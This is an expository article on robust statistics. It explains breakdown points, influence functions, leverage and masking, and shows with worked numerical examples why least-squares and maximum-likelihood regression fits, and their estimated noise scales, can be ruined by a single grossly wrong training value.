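# Why least-squares and maximum-likelihood training break down under gross errors in the training data

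## Gross errors in training data and the definition of the breakdown point

Regression predicts a number, the target, from other numbers, the inputs. For example, it might predict a house's price from its floor area and age, or tomorrow's electricity demand from today's weather. Someone collects examples that contain both the inputs and the target, picks a family of candidate rules, such as straight lines or all the functions that a given neural network can compute, and has a computer search for the rule that fits the examples best. The resulting model is called a learned regressor. The usual definition of "best" is two centuries old, and it has a weakness that statisticians have studied closely since the 1960s. A single training example, if it is wrong enough, can move the fitted rule arbitrarily far from the truth. Statisticians say that such a fit has a breakdown point of zero.

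### Least squares and maximum likelihood

Suppose the rule is a straight line that predicts *a* + *bx* for an input *x*. Each example's residual is the observed target minus the prediction, *r* = *y* − (*a* + *bx*). Least squares means choosing the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. In *A Multiple Regression Technique for Detecting Outliers*, Leroy and Rousseeuw (1985) attribute its popularity to its explicit formulas, which made it the only feasible method before computers, and to its attractive mathematical properties when the errors follow a bell curve.

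Least squares minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so a residual of 10 adds 100 to the sum, as much as a hundred residuals of 1. The best fit therefore tends to make many small residuals slightly larger in order to shrink one large residual. This is easiest to see in the simplest case, where there are no inputs and the rule predicts the same number *c* for everything. The slope of the sum of (*y* − *c*)² with respect to *c* is −2 times the sum of (*y* − *c*), which is zero exactly when *c* is the average of the targets, so the least-squares fit is the ordinary mean.

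Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. Assume that each target equals the rule's prediction plus a random error from a bell curve (a normal or Gaussian distribution) of typical size σ, the noise scale. The probability density of a residual *r* is then proportional to (1/σ)·exp(−*r*²/2σ²). Multiply the densities of *n* independent examples, take the logarithm, and the result, apart from a constant, is

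−*n* log σ − (sum of *r*²)/(2σ²).

For a fixed σ, the likelihood is largest when the sum of squared residuals is smallest, so the fitted rule is again the least-squares rule. The formula also explains why the fit is sensitive to bad data. The assumed bell curve makes no allowance for errors such as a mistyped number, and it gives a residual of ten σ a density about 10²² times lower than a residual of zero. A rule that leaves one such residual therefore makes the data extremely improbable, and maximum-likelihood training will change the rule to reduce that residual.

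### The gross-error model

Real data do contain such mistakes: a slipped decimal point, a price in the wrong currency, a value copied from the next row. The standard description of them is a mixture. If *F* is the distribution that the modeller assumed, the data actually come from

(1 − ε)·*F* + ε·*H*,

where ε is a fraction between 0 and 1 and *H* is any distribution whatever. Picture a biased coin for each observation. With probability 1 − ε the observation is an honest draw from *F*, and with probability ε it comes from *H*, which may scatter values at random, pile them all on one point, or follow the wishes of somebody who knows exactly how the fit works.

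Peter Huber worked with this gross-error model in 1964. Frank Hampel, who later introduced the breakdown point, thought the model was too narrow in theory but captured the most important departures from the ideal (Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*). It omits slight errors in every observation at once, such as rounding. Hampel preferred to measure departures by the Prohorov distance between distributions, which allows a few observations to take any value and all of them to shift a little. The simpler gross-error model is enough for a training set with a few badly wrong rows.

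In regression, the effect of a gross error depends on which part of the row is wrong. Target contamination corrupts the value to be predicted but leaves the inputs correct, while input contamination corrupts the inputs. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, calls the two fundamentally different, because a row with extreme inputs also gains leverage, which is greater influence on the fitted value at its own position. A method that protects against target contamination may not protect against input contamination.

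### Ten numbers, one bad value, then five

Take ten measurements of the same quantity:

12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 26.

They add up to 190, so the mean is 19. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values in order, is also 19.

If a clerk drops the decimal point and 26.00 enters the file as 2600, the mean jumps to 276.4, more than ten times any genuine measurement. The median stays at 19, because the fifth and sixth values are still 18 and 20. With an arbitrary value *v* in place of the 26, the mean is 16.4 + *v*/10, so a large enough *v* can push it past any bound.

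The median also fails, but only with more bad values. If the five smallest numbers are each replaced by 2600, the file holds 20, 21, 23, 24, 26 and five copies of 2600. The median is then 1313, halfway between 26 and 2600, and the mean is 1311.4. Changing the bad value can now move both estimates arbitrarily far. With only four bad values, the median must stay within the range of the genuine measurements.

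Deleting extreme values before averaging requires a cutoff, and the usual cutoffs are computed from the same contaminated data. The textbook chapter *Robust estimators* describes this problem. In a sample of ten, no value can lie more than about 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, so the common rule of discarding values more than three standard deviations away would discard nothing here, not even 2600.

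### Two definitions, and why "1/n" and "zero" agree

David Donoho and Peter Huber made a formal definition out of this kind of counting in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate it. Start from a sample *X* of *n* observations and an estimate *T*(*X*). Replace up to *m* of the observations by any values at all, call the result *X*′, and recompute. The finite-sample breakdown point is

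(1/*n*) × the smallest *m* for which the distance between *T*(*X*′) and *T*(*X*) has no upper limit.

For the ten measurements, this gives a breakdown point of 1/10 for the mean and 5/10 for the median. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's general breakdown point as (*n* + 1)/2, rounded down to a whole number, divided by *n*. The coefficients of a least-squares regression have a breakdown point of 1/*n* because, as Leroy and Rousseeuw write, "one bad point is sufficient".

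The older definition, from Hampel's (1971) *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, does not depend on a particular sample. It applies to a sequence of estimators, one for each sample size. Davies and Gather use a later form, in which *T*(*F*) is the value that the estimate takes when the data have exactly the distribution *F*. The breakdown point is the smallest ε such that distributions within a distance ε of *F* can move *T* arbitrarily far from *T*(*F*). They scale the distance so that it never exceeds 1, and require that replacing a fraction ε of *F* with any other distribution moves it by at most ε. Every gross-error mixture with fraction ε therefore lies within ε of *F*.

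If *F* has mean μ and *H* has mean *h*, the mixture (1 − ε)*F* + ε*H* has mean (1 − ε)μ + ε*h*. For any ε > 0, a large enough *h* makes this mean exceed any bound. The breakdown point of the mean is therefore zero, while that of the median is one half.

The finite-sample breakdown point of 1/*n* and the asymptotic value of zero describe the same result. A single bad observation is enough to ruin the estimate at every sample size, and 1/*n* tends to zero as *n* grows. Some of the confusion in the literature comes from a third convention. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, counts the largest number of bad observations that an estimate tolerates instead of the smallest number that ruins it. Under that convention, the mean has a breakdown point of exactly 0 at every sample size, and the median of ten numbers has a breakdown point of 4/10 instead of 5/10. Hampel himself never felt the need for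 a general finite-sample definition because he thought different problems call for different ones.

A bad value may do little damage even when the breakdown point is zero. The 2600 that added 257 to the mean of ten numbers would add only about 0.0026 to the mean of a million numbers. To shift the larger mean by 257, the bad value would have to be about a hundred thousand times further from the other values, which the definition allows.

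### The influence function

Hampel had a second tool, and the breakdown point began as a supplement to it. The influence function is the change in an estimate, per unit of contamination, when a vanishing fraction of bad data sits at one given point *z*:

IF(*z*) = the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [*T*((1 − ε)*F* + ε at *z*) − *T*(*F*)] / ε.

If a fraction ε of the data is replaced by points at *z*, the mean changes from μ to (1 − ε)μ + ε*z*, a difference of ε(*z* − μ). Dividing by ε gives the influence of a point at *z* on the mean, *z* − μ, which grows without limit as *z* moves away from μ.

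Suppose a small fraction ε of the data consists of gross errors far to the right of the median. The new median *t* satisfies (1 − ε)·*F*(*t*) = 1/2, where *F*(*t*) is the share of clean data below *t*. So *F*(*t*) is roughly 1/2 + ε/2, and the median moves by about ε/(2*f*), where *f* is the density of the clean data at the old median. For a standard bell curve, the influence is about 1.25 for any point above the median and −1.25 for any point below it, so values of 26 and 2600 shift the median equally.

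The influence function is a slope at zero contamination. It measures how an estimate responds to a trace of bad data, not how much bad data would destroy the estimate. An estimator can therefore have bounded influence and still fail when only a few values are bad. For example, a trimmed mean that drops the smallest and largest of the ten measurements and averages the other eight has bounded influence, as the median does. Yet two bad values that are both far too large ruin it, because trimming removes only one of them.

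Hampel explained the connection geometrically. A slope is useful for extrapolation only up to some distance, and the simplest indication of that distance he could think of was the distance to the nearest pole, where the estimate goes to infinity. His rule of thumb was that the linear extrapolation is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The median of normally distributed data has a breakdown point of 50%. At a quarter of that, 12.5% contamination, the slope predicts a worst-case shift of 0.157 standard deviations, while the true figure is 0.180. At 25% contamination, the prediction is 0.313 and the true figure is 0.431. "Very accurate" is generous for this case, but the predictions have the right order of magnitude.

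### Why one half is the ceiling

The usual explanation for the 50% ceiling on the breakdown point, which Leroy and Rousseeuw give, is that once more than half of the data are bad, nobody can tell the good from the bad. This depends on a condition that people often leave unstated, that the estimate must move with the data. If every measurement rises by 1000, the estimate must rise by 1000 as well. Statisticians call this translation equivariance, and both the mean and the median have it.

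The proof from this condition follows Hannu Oja, one of the discussants of Davies and Gather. Adding 1000 to the first five of the ten original measurements gives data set A, and subtracting 1000 from the last five of the original measurements gives data set B. Each set keeps five of the original numbers. Since A is B with 1000 added to every entry, the two estimates must differ by exactly 1000, so at least one of them must lie 500 or more from the original estimate. The same argument works with any larger number in place of 1000, so corrupting half of the data is always enough to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

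The same argument applies to estimates of spread, which should double when every data value doubles. Multiplying one half of the sample by a huge factor gives the same data, in different units, as dividing the other half by that factor. The two spread estimates must therefore differ by that factor, so as it grows, at least one of them must approach infinity or zero. Statisticians count both as breakdown.

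In regression, the corresponding transformation adds a multiple of the input to every target, which should change the fitted slope by that multiple. The upper bound on the breakdown point can then be lower than one half, because rows with an input of zero do not change and give no information about the slope of a line through the origin. If two thirds of the rows have an input of zero, the bound of Davies and Gather falls to one sixth, half of the remaining third.

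The ceiling describes a worst case, which can be rather special. Davies and Gather take the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 together with the same three numbers shifted up by a large amount. By the argument above, every equivariant estimate must fail on this sample. But if one of the shifted numbers is changed by 0.01, the two halves no longer match, and it is easy to construct an equivariant estimate that does not fail.

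The definitions count whole rows, so a row with one wrong entry counts as bad. Werner describes a model in which single cells of the table contain errors independently. In that model, if each of 100 inputs is wrong in 1% of rows, only about 37% of rows are free of error. The share of bad rows is then above the ceiling, although 99% of the entries are correct.

### Estimates that cannot leave a bounded range

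Without equivariance, the ceiling on the breakdown point disappears and the definition loses much of its meaning. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 0 has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible value. Davies and Gather give a more troubling example, the least-squares slope clipped to the range from −*n* to *n*. The result stays in that range for every data set, so its breakdown point is also 1. Yet the clipped slope is a reasonable estimator on clean data, because with enough observations the limits lie far outside any plausible value and the clipping has no effect.

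Suppose, similarly, that the ten measurements are percentages and that we clip their mean to the range from 0 to 100. The lost decimal point now gives an estimate of 100. Under the definition this is not a breakdown, because 100 is finite, but the estimate is about as wrong as it could be. Clipping still helps, since it limits the error to 81 instead of 257, and Davies and Gather accept that using prior knowledge of the range can be legitimate. But a breakdown point of 1 no longer separates good estimators from bad ones. Xuming He, another discussant, wrote that when he hears of a breakdown point of 1, he tends to suspect that the notion has been used inappropriately. The same difficulty arises for a neural network whose last layer squeezes every output into a fixed interval, if we judge breakdown by the size of its predictions.

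Statisticians disagree about how to repair the definition. Oja and David Tyler both raise the option of counting an estimate as broken down when it reaches the edge of its possible range. The clipped slope then breaks down after one bad observation, as it should. Marc Genton and André Lucas object that an estimate can also fail in the middle of its range. Their example is a time series in which each value equals θ times the previous one plus noise, with θ between −1 and 1. Replacing one value with an enormous number moves the least-squares estimate of θ close to 0, whatever the other values are. They would therefore say that an estimate breaks down when it no longer carries information about the uncorrupted data.

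Davies and Gather reject this in their rejoinder. Adding a tiny data-dependent change to the clipped slope restores its score of 1 under the new definition, and in their view breakdown has always been about how far an estimate moves, which the new definition does not measure. They suggest redefining distance instead, so that the parameter values that count as failure lie infinitely far from all the others. This works formally, but someone still has to decide which values count as failure, and Davies and Gather concede that this can only be judged case by case.

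### Maximum bias, and accuracy on clean data

Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion", and it is rough in at least two ways that matter when choosing a method. First, it gives the fraction of corrupted data at which the error can become arbitrarily large, but not how large the error can get below that fraction. The maximum bias measures this, as the largest error that a given fraction of corrupted data can cause. For the ten measurements, we can calculate it by hand by finding the worst choice of which values to replace and what to replace them with.

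| Values replaced | Largest shift of the mean | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1.5 |
| 2 | no limit | 3 |
| 3 | no limit | 4.5 |
| 4 | no limit | 6 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit |

An estimator with a breakdown point of one half can be badly wrong long before half of the data are bad. A shift of 6 on a true value of 19 is not a breakdown, but few users would accept it. For a large sample from a bell curve, the same calculation gives worst-case shifts of the median of 0.14 standard deviations at 10% contamination, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%.

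The breakdown point also leaves out accuracy on clean data. For bell-curve data without errors, the median of a large sample has a variance about 1.57 times that of the mean, so it needs some 57% more observations to be as accurate. The estimate that always returns 0 never breaks down, however inaccurate it is. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, look instead for estimates that minimise a combination of variance and bias over the whole neighbourhood of contaminated distributions, including lopsided ones. He's advice to practitioners is similar. Asked whether there are good reasons to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, he answers "Usually not", since a method has to balance breakdown against its other qualities.

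## How one observation moves a least-squares fit without limit

A short proof shows that one bad point can ruin a least-squares regression, and the same algebra gives the distance each prediction moves.

### Every prediction is a weighted sum of the targets

For a line *a* + *bx*, the sum of squared residuals is smallest where its derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are both zero. That gives two conditions on the residuals *r*:

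sum of *r* = 0, and sum of *x*·*r* = 0.

Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the inputs and of the targets, and let *S* be the sum of the squared distances (*x* − x̄)². Solving the two conditions gives a line through the point (x̄, ȳ) with slope

*b* = [sum of (*x*ⱼ − x̄)·*y*ⱼ] / *S*,

so the prediction at any input *x* is

sum over all rows *j* of [1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)(*x*ⱼ − x̄)/*S*]·*y*ⱼ.

The square brackets contain only inputs, so an error of size *D* in one target moves the prediction at *x* by *D* times a fixed number, whatever the other targets are. Doubling the error doubles the movement, however large the error is.

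The same holds with several inputs. The inputs form a matrix *X* with one row per observation and a column of ones for the constant term. The vector of fitted values is *Hy*, where *H* = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ. John Tukey named *H* the hat matrix because it turns *y* into ŷ ("y-hat"), the usual symbol for the fitted values (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978, *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*). An error in target *j* changes fitted value *i* by the error times the entry of *H* in row *i* and column *j*.

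The diagonal entry for a row is its leverage, the share of a change in that row's target that passes into the fitted value at the same row. Hoaglin and Welsch show that leverage always lies between 0 and 1, and that the leverages of all rows add up to *p*, the number of fitted coefficients. The average leverage is therefore *p*/*n*, and they suggest examining any row whose leverage exceeds 2*p*/*n*. A row with a leverage of 1 in effect has its own coefficient, so the model fits its target exactly, whatever the value.

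### Five points on a line

The points with inputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and targets 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 lie exactly on *y* = 2*x*, with x̄ = 2 and *S* = 10. Adding *D* to the last target raises the slope by (4 − 2)/10 times *D*, or 0.2*D*, and moves each prediction by *D* times the corresponding entry in the last column of the hat matrix. For *D* = 1000 the fitted line is *y* = 202*x* − 200.

| Input | Target | Multiple of *D* | Prediction | Residual |
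|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −200 | 200 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 204 | −200 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.4 | 406 | −400 |
| 4 | 1008 | 0.6 | 608 | 400 |

The line *y* = 2*x* fits four rows perfectly and has a sum of squares of 1,000,000, all from the last row. The new line misses four of the five rows by hundreds, but its sum of squares is only 400,000. The prediction at 0 moves opposite to the error because the line tilts around a point near the middle of the data.

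Adding rows reduces the effect of a wrong target, as it does for the mean. With a thousand evenly spaced inputs, the last one has leverage of about 0.004, so an error of 1000 in its target moves the prediction there by about 4.

The noise itself can also produce such values. In *Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and Their Breakdown Points*, He, Jureckova and colleagues (1988) compared the probability that the worst fitted value misses by more than some large amount with the probability that a single random error exceeds that amount. For normally distributed noise, the ratio of the first probability's logarithm to the second's tends to 1/*h* as the amount grows, where *h* is the highest leverage. This limit is *n* for an average of *n* numbers but only 1.67 for the five-point line, where *h* is 0.6. If the tails of the noise shrink like a power, as in Student's *t* distribution, the ratio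 tends to 1 at every sample size, so by this measure least squares on *n* rows protects against extreme misses no better than a single observation.

### A far-away input takes over the line

Leverage depends on the inputs, so an error in an input changes the leverage itself. Keep the rows at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and put the fifth at an input *t*. The formula for its leverage simplifies to

1 − 4 / (5 + 0.8(*t* − 1.5)²).

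The leverage is 0.6 at *t* = 4, about 0.94 at *t* = 10 and 0.9995 at *t* = 100. As *t* goes to infinity, it tends to 1 and the line passes through the fifth point, however wrong that point is.

Suppose the fifth target is still the correct 8, but somebody typed 100 instead of 4 for its input. The fitted slope falls from 2 to 0.05. An input error alone flattens the line but does not send the slope to infinity, because a line through a distant point at an ordinary height is nearly flat. The slope can grow without limit only if the target is also wrong. If the row has input *t* and target 1000*t*, the slope approaches 1000 as *t* grows, and any other number would work in place of 1000.

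More data protect a fit less against a wrong input than against a wrong target. In a million rows, a single input a thousand standard deviations from the rest has a leverage of one half. If its target is an ordinary value, it cuts the fitted slope roughly in half. Entering a value in millimeters in a column of meters can produce an error of that size.

The most extreme inputs usually carry the most information about the slope, as Hoaglin and Welsch point out, so large leverage is not a fault in itself. In the five-point example, removing a correct row at 4 would halve *S* from 10 to 5 and so double the variance of the estimated slope. The estimator in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) uses this information by drawing on the rows with the largest inputs, which robust methods usually trim away. It is meant for data in which someone who sees the inputs corrupts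 a fraction of the targets but leaves the inputs alone.

### Absolute values instead of squares

An obvious remedy is least absolute deviations, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of absolute residuals instead of squared residuals. A residual of 1000 then counts a thousand times as much as a residual of 1, rather than a million times. When the model has no inputs and fits only a constant, this criterion gives the median.

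In the five-point example it recovers *y* = 2*x* exactly, for any *D*. To see why, let another line differ from *y* = 2*x* by *d*(*x*) at input *x*. Since *d* is itself a straight line,

*d*(4) = *d*(3) + ½*d*(2) − ½*d*(0).

Therefore, |*d*(4)| is smaller than |*d*(0)| + |*d*(1)| + |*d*(2)| + |*d*(3)| unless *d* is zero everywhere. Switching to the other line reduces the bad row's absolute residual by at most |*d*(4)| and increases the sum of the four good rows' absolute residuals by more than that. So the best line stays the same however large *D* is.

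This depends on where the inputs lie. If the last row has a correctly recorded input of 6, adding 1000 to its target again raises it from 12 to 1012. As the line turns upward around the point (1, 2), each unit of extra slope adds 1, 0, 1 and 2 to the absolute residuals of the good points, 4 in total, and takes 5 off that of the bad point. The sum of absolute residuals therefore keeps falling until the line passes through the bad point, at a slope of 202. The line is drawn to the bad point in this way once the last input exceeds 5.

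### Why a bounded pull is not enough

Least absolute deviations is an M-estimator, a method that minimizes the sum of a chosen loss over the residuals. The derivative of the loss, called the score ψ, measures how strongly a residual pulls on the fit. The score is proportional to the residual for least squares and is +1 or −1 for absolute deviations. Huber's score equals the residual up to a cutoff *k* and stays at ±*k* beyond it, so small residuals behave as in least squares and large ones as in absolute deviations. All three scores are non-decreasing, so a larger residual never pulls less strongly than a smaller one.

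When the task is to estimate one number θ, the estimate solves

sum of ψ(*y* − θ) = 0,

and a bounded score gives excellent protection. Suppose that *m* bad values have dragged θ far above all the good ones. Each of the *n* − *m* good values then pulls down with the full force *k*, while each bad value pulls up with at most *k*. The forces cannot balance unless *m* is at least half of *n*. For example, take the ten measurements from 12 to 26, whose mean and median were both 19, and a Huber score with a cutoff of 3. Turning the 26 into 2600 changes nothing, since 26 already pulled with full force. The worst single change, replacing the 12 by an enormous number, moves the estimate to 20.5. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) uses the same balance to calculate the damage from any number of bad values: the largest possible shift is the largest one at which the equation still has a solution.

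A regression line has to satisfy a second equation,

sum of *x*·ψ(*r*) = 0,

in which the input multiplies the pull. The score is bounded but the product is not. Take the rows at 0, 1, 2 and 3 again, with a fifth row at a huge input *t*. The four good rows contribute at most (0 + 1 + 2 + 3)·*k* = 6*k* to the sum, so the fifth row's *t*·ψ(*r*) cannot exceed 6*k* either, and its ψ(*r*) is at most 6*k*/*t*. With a cutoff of 1.5 and an input of 1000, that is 0.009. A Huber score this small means a residual this small. The line passes within 0.009 of the fifth point, whether its target is eight or eight billion.

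The same argument works for any number of rows. The 6 becomes the sum of the absolute values of the good inputs, and the bad row can always have a larger *t*. If its target is *B* times *t*, the intercept or the slope must grow without limit as *B* does. One row is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/*n*, the same as for least squares. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, state the result for every M-estimator with a non-decreasing score and trace the argument to work by Maronna, Bustos and Yohai in 1979. The argument does not apply to scores that fall back towards zero for very large residuals, which a later section covers.

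### When the inputs are safe

The proof assumes that the corrupter can choose a row's input. But in a planned experiment the experimenter sets the doses or temperatures in advance, and in other studies the inputs are categories such as treatment and control. Mizera and Müller argue that in such cases the breakdown point should count only wrong targets. Under that definition, the Huber and absolute-deviation fits have breakdown points well above 1/*n*.

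The size of the improvement depends on the layout of the inputs. A straight line fitted by absolute deviations breaks down when, for some point on the input axis, the rows with bad targets make up at least half of the total distance of all rows from that point. In the five-point example, two bad rows are enough, because the inputs 3 and 4 make up 7 of the 10 units of distance from 0. If we add 3000 and 4000 to their targets, the line *y* = 2*x* has a total absolute residual of 7000, while *y* = 1002*x* has 3000. The breakdown point for target contamination is therefore 2/5.

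For many evenly spaced inputs it is about one quarter. The worst pivot lies a quarter of the way along the range, because the furthest quarter of the rows then holds half of the total distance. Mizera and Müller show that no layout does better than about a quarter for a line with an intercept. An experiment with half of its rows at each end of the range also reaches a quarter, because a majority of the rows at one end is enough to move that end of the line.

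He and colleagues showed that when only the targets are corrupt, fitting a line through the origin to evenly spaced inputs by least absolute deviations has a breakdown point of 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29. Donoho and Huber had remarked in 1983 that it was one half, which was a common belief. He and colleagues also proved that any loss that stays within a fixed distance of the absolute value gives a fit within a fixed distance of the absolute-deviation fit, so Huber's method breaks down at essentially the same point.

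When inputs are unreliable, the usual fix is to reduce the influence of rows with large inputs. *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025) multiplies each row by the smaller of 1 and a constant *b* divided by the size of the row's input vector. This bounds the product of input and score, which the plain Huber method leaves unbounded. Another option is to discard rows with suspicious inputs before fitting. In simulations with 200 rows, 40 inputs and 10% adversarial contamination, *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) reports that filtering out 30 rows this way substantially reduced the error of Huber regression.

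According to Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, the methods then using such weights had a breakdown point of at most 1/(*p* + 1), where *p* is the number of coefficients. That is one third for a straight line and one eleventh for ten coefficients. Rousseeuw tested this with 30 good points around the line *y* = *x* + 2 and 20 bad ones clustered around (7, 2), so the contamination was 40%, deliberately above the one-third limit. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 instead of 1, and Huber's method and two weighted versions of it gave almost the same line.

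### Masking

Looking for bad rows by fitting the model and inspecting the largest residuals works poorly, because the fit has already moved towards the bad row. When a row's target is wrong by *D* and the other rows lie on a line, its least-squares residual is (1 − leverage)·*D*. In the five-point example with *D* = 1000, the bad row has a residual of 400, and the good row next to it has one of −400. With the mistyped input of 100, the four good rows have residuals of −2.90, −0.95, 1.00 and 2.95, and the bad row has −0.10, so deleting the worst-fitting row would remove a good one. Statisticians call this masking.

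Dividing each residual by 1 − leverage exposes a single bad row, because the result is the error the model would make on each row if it had been fitted without that row. Hoaglin and Welsch recommend checking these residuals together with the leverage. For the mistyped row, the division changes the residual from −0.10 to −192, the row's full distance from the true line.

Their example, the strength of ten wooden beams, shows why both numbers matter. Beam 6 has the largest raw residual, but leaving it out changes the coefficients only about a quarter as much as leaving out beam 4, whose residual is much smaller. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.604, because its combination of density and moisture content is unusual, although neither value is extreme on its own. With more than two inputs, a plot may not reveal such a row.

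Two bad rows can pass both checks. Suppose the mistyped row is entered twice, so that the file holds the four good rows and two copies of (100, 8). Each copy now has a leverage of 0.50, below the warning level of 2*p*/*n* = 0.67. If we delete one copy, the other still keeps the line close to that point, and the prediction for the deleted row is 8.10 against a recorded 8. SAS's *Robust Regression Examples* repeats a warning from Rousseeuw and van Zomeren that several outliers together need not have large diagonal entries in the hat matrix.

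Masking also affects newer tools that analysts in economics and medicine use to check whether dropping a few rows would reverse a study's conclusion. In one trial of small loans, dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed it. There are too many subsets to try them all, so a popular shortcut estimates the effect of dropping rows from the derivative of a coefficient with respect to each row's weight. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) shows that this derivative is a leverage-like term times the residual, so the shortcut can miss a row with extreme leverage and a small residual. Dropping the single mistyped row above changes the slope by 1.95, but the derivative predicts a change of 0.001. Of the methods the paper compares, only a greedy search, which removes one row, refits and repeats, passed every test.

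Masking is just as common in real measurements. A much-studied data set records 21 days at a plant that turns ammonia into nitric acid, and most statisticians who examined it concluded that days 1, 3, 4 and 21 are outliers. Leroy and Rousseeuw list the least-squares residuals of those days, divided by the estimated noise scale, as 1.00, 1.40, 1.76 and −2.23, all inside the usual band of ±2.5. When they minimize the median squared residual instead of the sum, the values for the same four days are 7.70, 7.14, 7.64 and −6.06.

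## Why maximum likelihood fails too, and how the estimated noise scale explodes

Least squares does not account for the size of the noise. Maximum likelihood usually estimates the noise scale together with the fitted rule, and it can also assume a noise distribution other than the bell curve. With a bell curve, estimating the scale is not enough for a wildly wrong target to be absorbed as unusual noise. The target still moves the rule, and the estimated scale grows without limit as the target's error grows. Some other distributions protect the predictions but not the scale, and a few protect both.

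### The penalty for an improbable observation

In practice, maximum-likelihood training minimizes the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability density that the model gives to an observation. As *p* approaches zero, −log *p* grows without limit. For a bell curve, the formula in the first section means that a residual *r* adds, apart from a constant,

log σ + *r*²/(2σ²).

With σ = 1, a typical residual adds about 0.5 to the loss, a residual of 10 adds 50, and a residual of 1000 adds 500,000. If 1% of the targets are wrong by 1000, they raise the average loss to about 5,000.

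Training can lower this loss by moving the predictions towards the bad targets or by raising σ. Raising σ from 1 to 100 adds log 100, about 4.6, to each observation's loss, but divides every squared term by 10,000. However small the share of bad data, this lowers the total loss if the errors are large enough.

Müller and Schäfer note in *Designs with High Breakdown Point in Nonlinear Models* that if the assumed density falls as the squared residual grows, the negative log-likelihood rises with the size of the residual. The noise need not be Gaussian for this to hold, but its distribution affects how fast the negative log-likelihood rises.

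### A bell curve fitted to data with 1% of bad values

Suppose that a fraction 1 − ε of the targets have mean μ and variance σ², and that the remaining ε all lie at μ + *d*. The overall mean is μ + ε*d*. The average squared distance from μ is (1 − ε)σ² + ε*d*², and subtracting the squared shift of the mean, ε²*d*², gives the variance around the new mean:

(1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)*d*².

The maximum-likelihood estimates are this mean and variance. With ε = 1% and *d* = 1000σ, the mean moves by 10σ. The variance becomes 0.99σ² + 9,900σ², so the fitted scale is about 99.5 times the true one.

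Nearly all the improvement in the loss comes from raising the scale. Moving the mean by 10σ while keeping the old scale lowers the average loss only from about 5,000 to 4,950. Raising the scale as well lowers it to 5.1. The fitted model's 95% range then extends about 195σ on either side of a mean that is 10σ off. That range contains the truth, but it is a hundred times too wide to be useful.

For large *d*, the mean shifts by ε*d* and the fitted scale is close to *d* times the square root of ε(1 − ε). Both grow in proportion to *d*, so the scale, like the mean, has a breakdown point of zero. At 1% contamination, the scale grows about ten times as fast as the mean.

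The influence function of the estimated noise scale is σ(*z*² − 1)/2 for an error of size *z*σ, so it grows with the square of the error, while that of the mean grows linearly. If 1% of the data have errors of 1000σ, extrapolating from the influence function gives a rise in the estimated scale of about 5,000σ, but the true rise is 98.5σ. Hampel's rule of thumb was to use such extrapolations only up to some fraction of the breakdown point, and the breakdown point here is zero.

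### Why a three-sigma rule misses one outlier in ten

After the fit, a bad value lies (1 − ε)*d* from the new mean. Divided by the new scale, this distance is always less than

the square root of (1 − ε)/ε.

When one value in ten is bad, the limit is the square root of 9, which is 3. This is why the three-sigma rule in the first section could not catch the 2600, which lies 2.99997 fitted scales from the mean. (The limit of 2.85 given there applies to the sample standard deviation, which divides by nine instead of ten.)

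At 1% contamination the limit is 9.95, so the rule flags the largest errors but misses smaller ones. With 1% of values at 1000σ, everything between about −288σ and +308σ passes, including an error of 200σ. Deleting the flagged values and refitting can expose that error, but only if the remaining errors are few enough to stand out in the next round.

More elaborate filters can have the same weakness. *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* (Hennig, 2004) describes a data set with 25 points around 0, 25 points around 5 and one outlier at 50. A published method for removing clutter before cluster analysis correctly labels the point at 50 as an outlier. If the data set also contains an outlier at 10¹⁰⁰, the method accepts the point at 50 as normal.

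### Laplace noise: the prediction holds, the scale does not

The fitted scale solves an equation that explains much of this. Let *z* be a residual divided by σ, and let ψ(*z*) be the slope of −log *f*, where *f* is the assumed noise density in standard units. This is the score of the previous section. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to σ to zero gives

average of *z*·ψ(*z*) = 1.

For a normal distribution, *z*·ψ(*z*) is *z*². For the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|*z*|), it is |*z*|. At the fitted scale, these terms sum to *n* over the *n* observations, and none is negative, so no single term can exceed *n*. Under Laplace noise, a residual of size *r* therefore means that σ must be at least *r*/*n*, which grows without limit as *r* does.

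Fitting the rule by maximum likelihood under Laplace noise is the same as least absolute deviations, which minimizes the sum of the absolute errors. When the rule is a single number, the fit is the median. The ten measurements from the first section, in which a lost decimal point turned 26 into 2600, show the difference. The table also includes the Cauchy distribution, whose tails fall off so slowly that it has no mean.

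| Assumed noise | Center with 26 | Center with 2600 | Scale with 26 | Scale with 2600 | Distance of 2600 from the center, in fitted scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 19 | 276.4 | 4.4 | 774.5 | 3.0 |
| Laplace | 19 | 19 | 3.8 | 261.2 | 9.9 |
| Cauchy | 19 | 18.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 | about 760 |

A Laplace model would thus go on predicting 19, but with an error bar about 70 times too wide.

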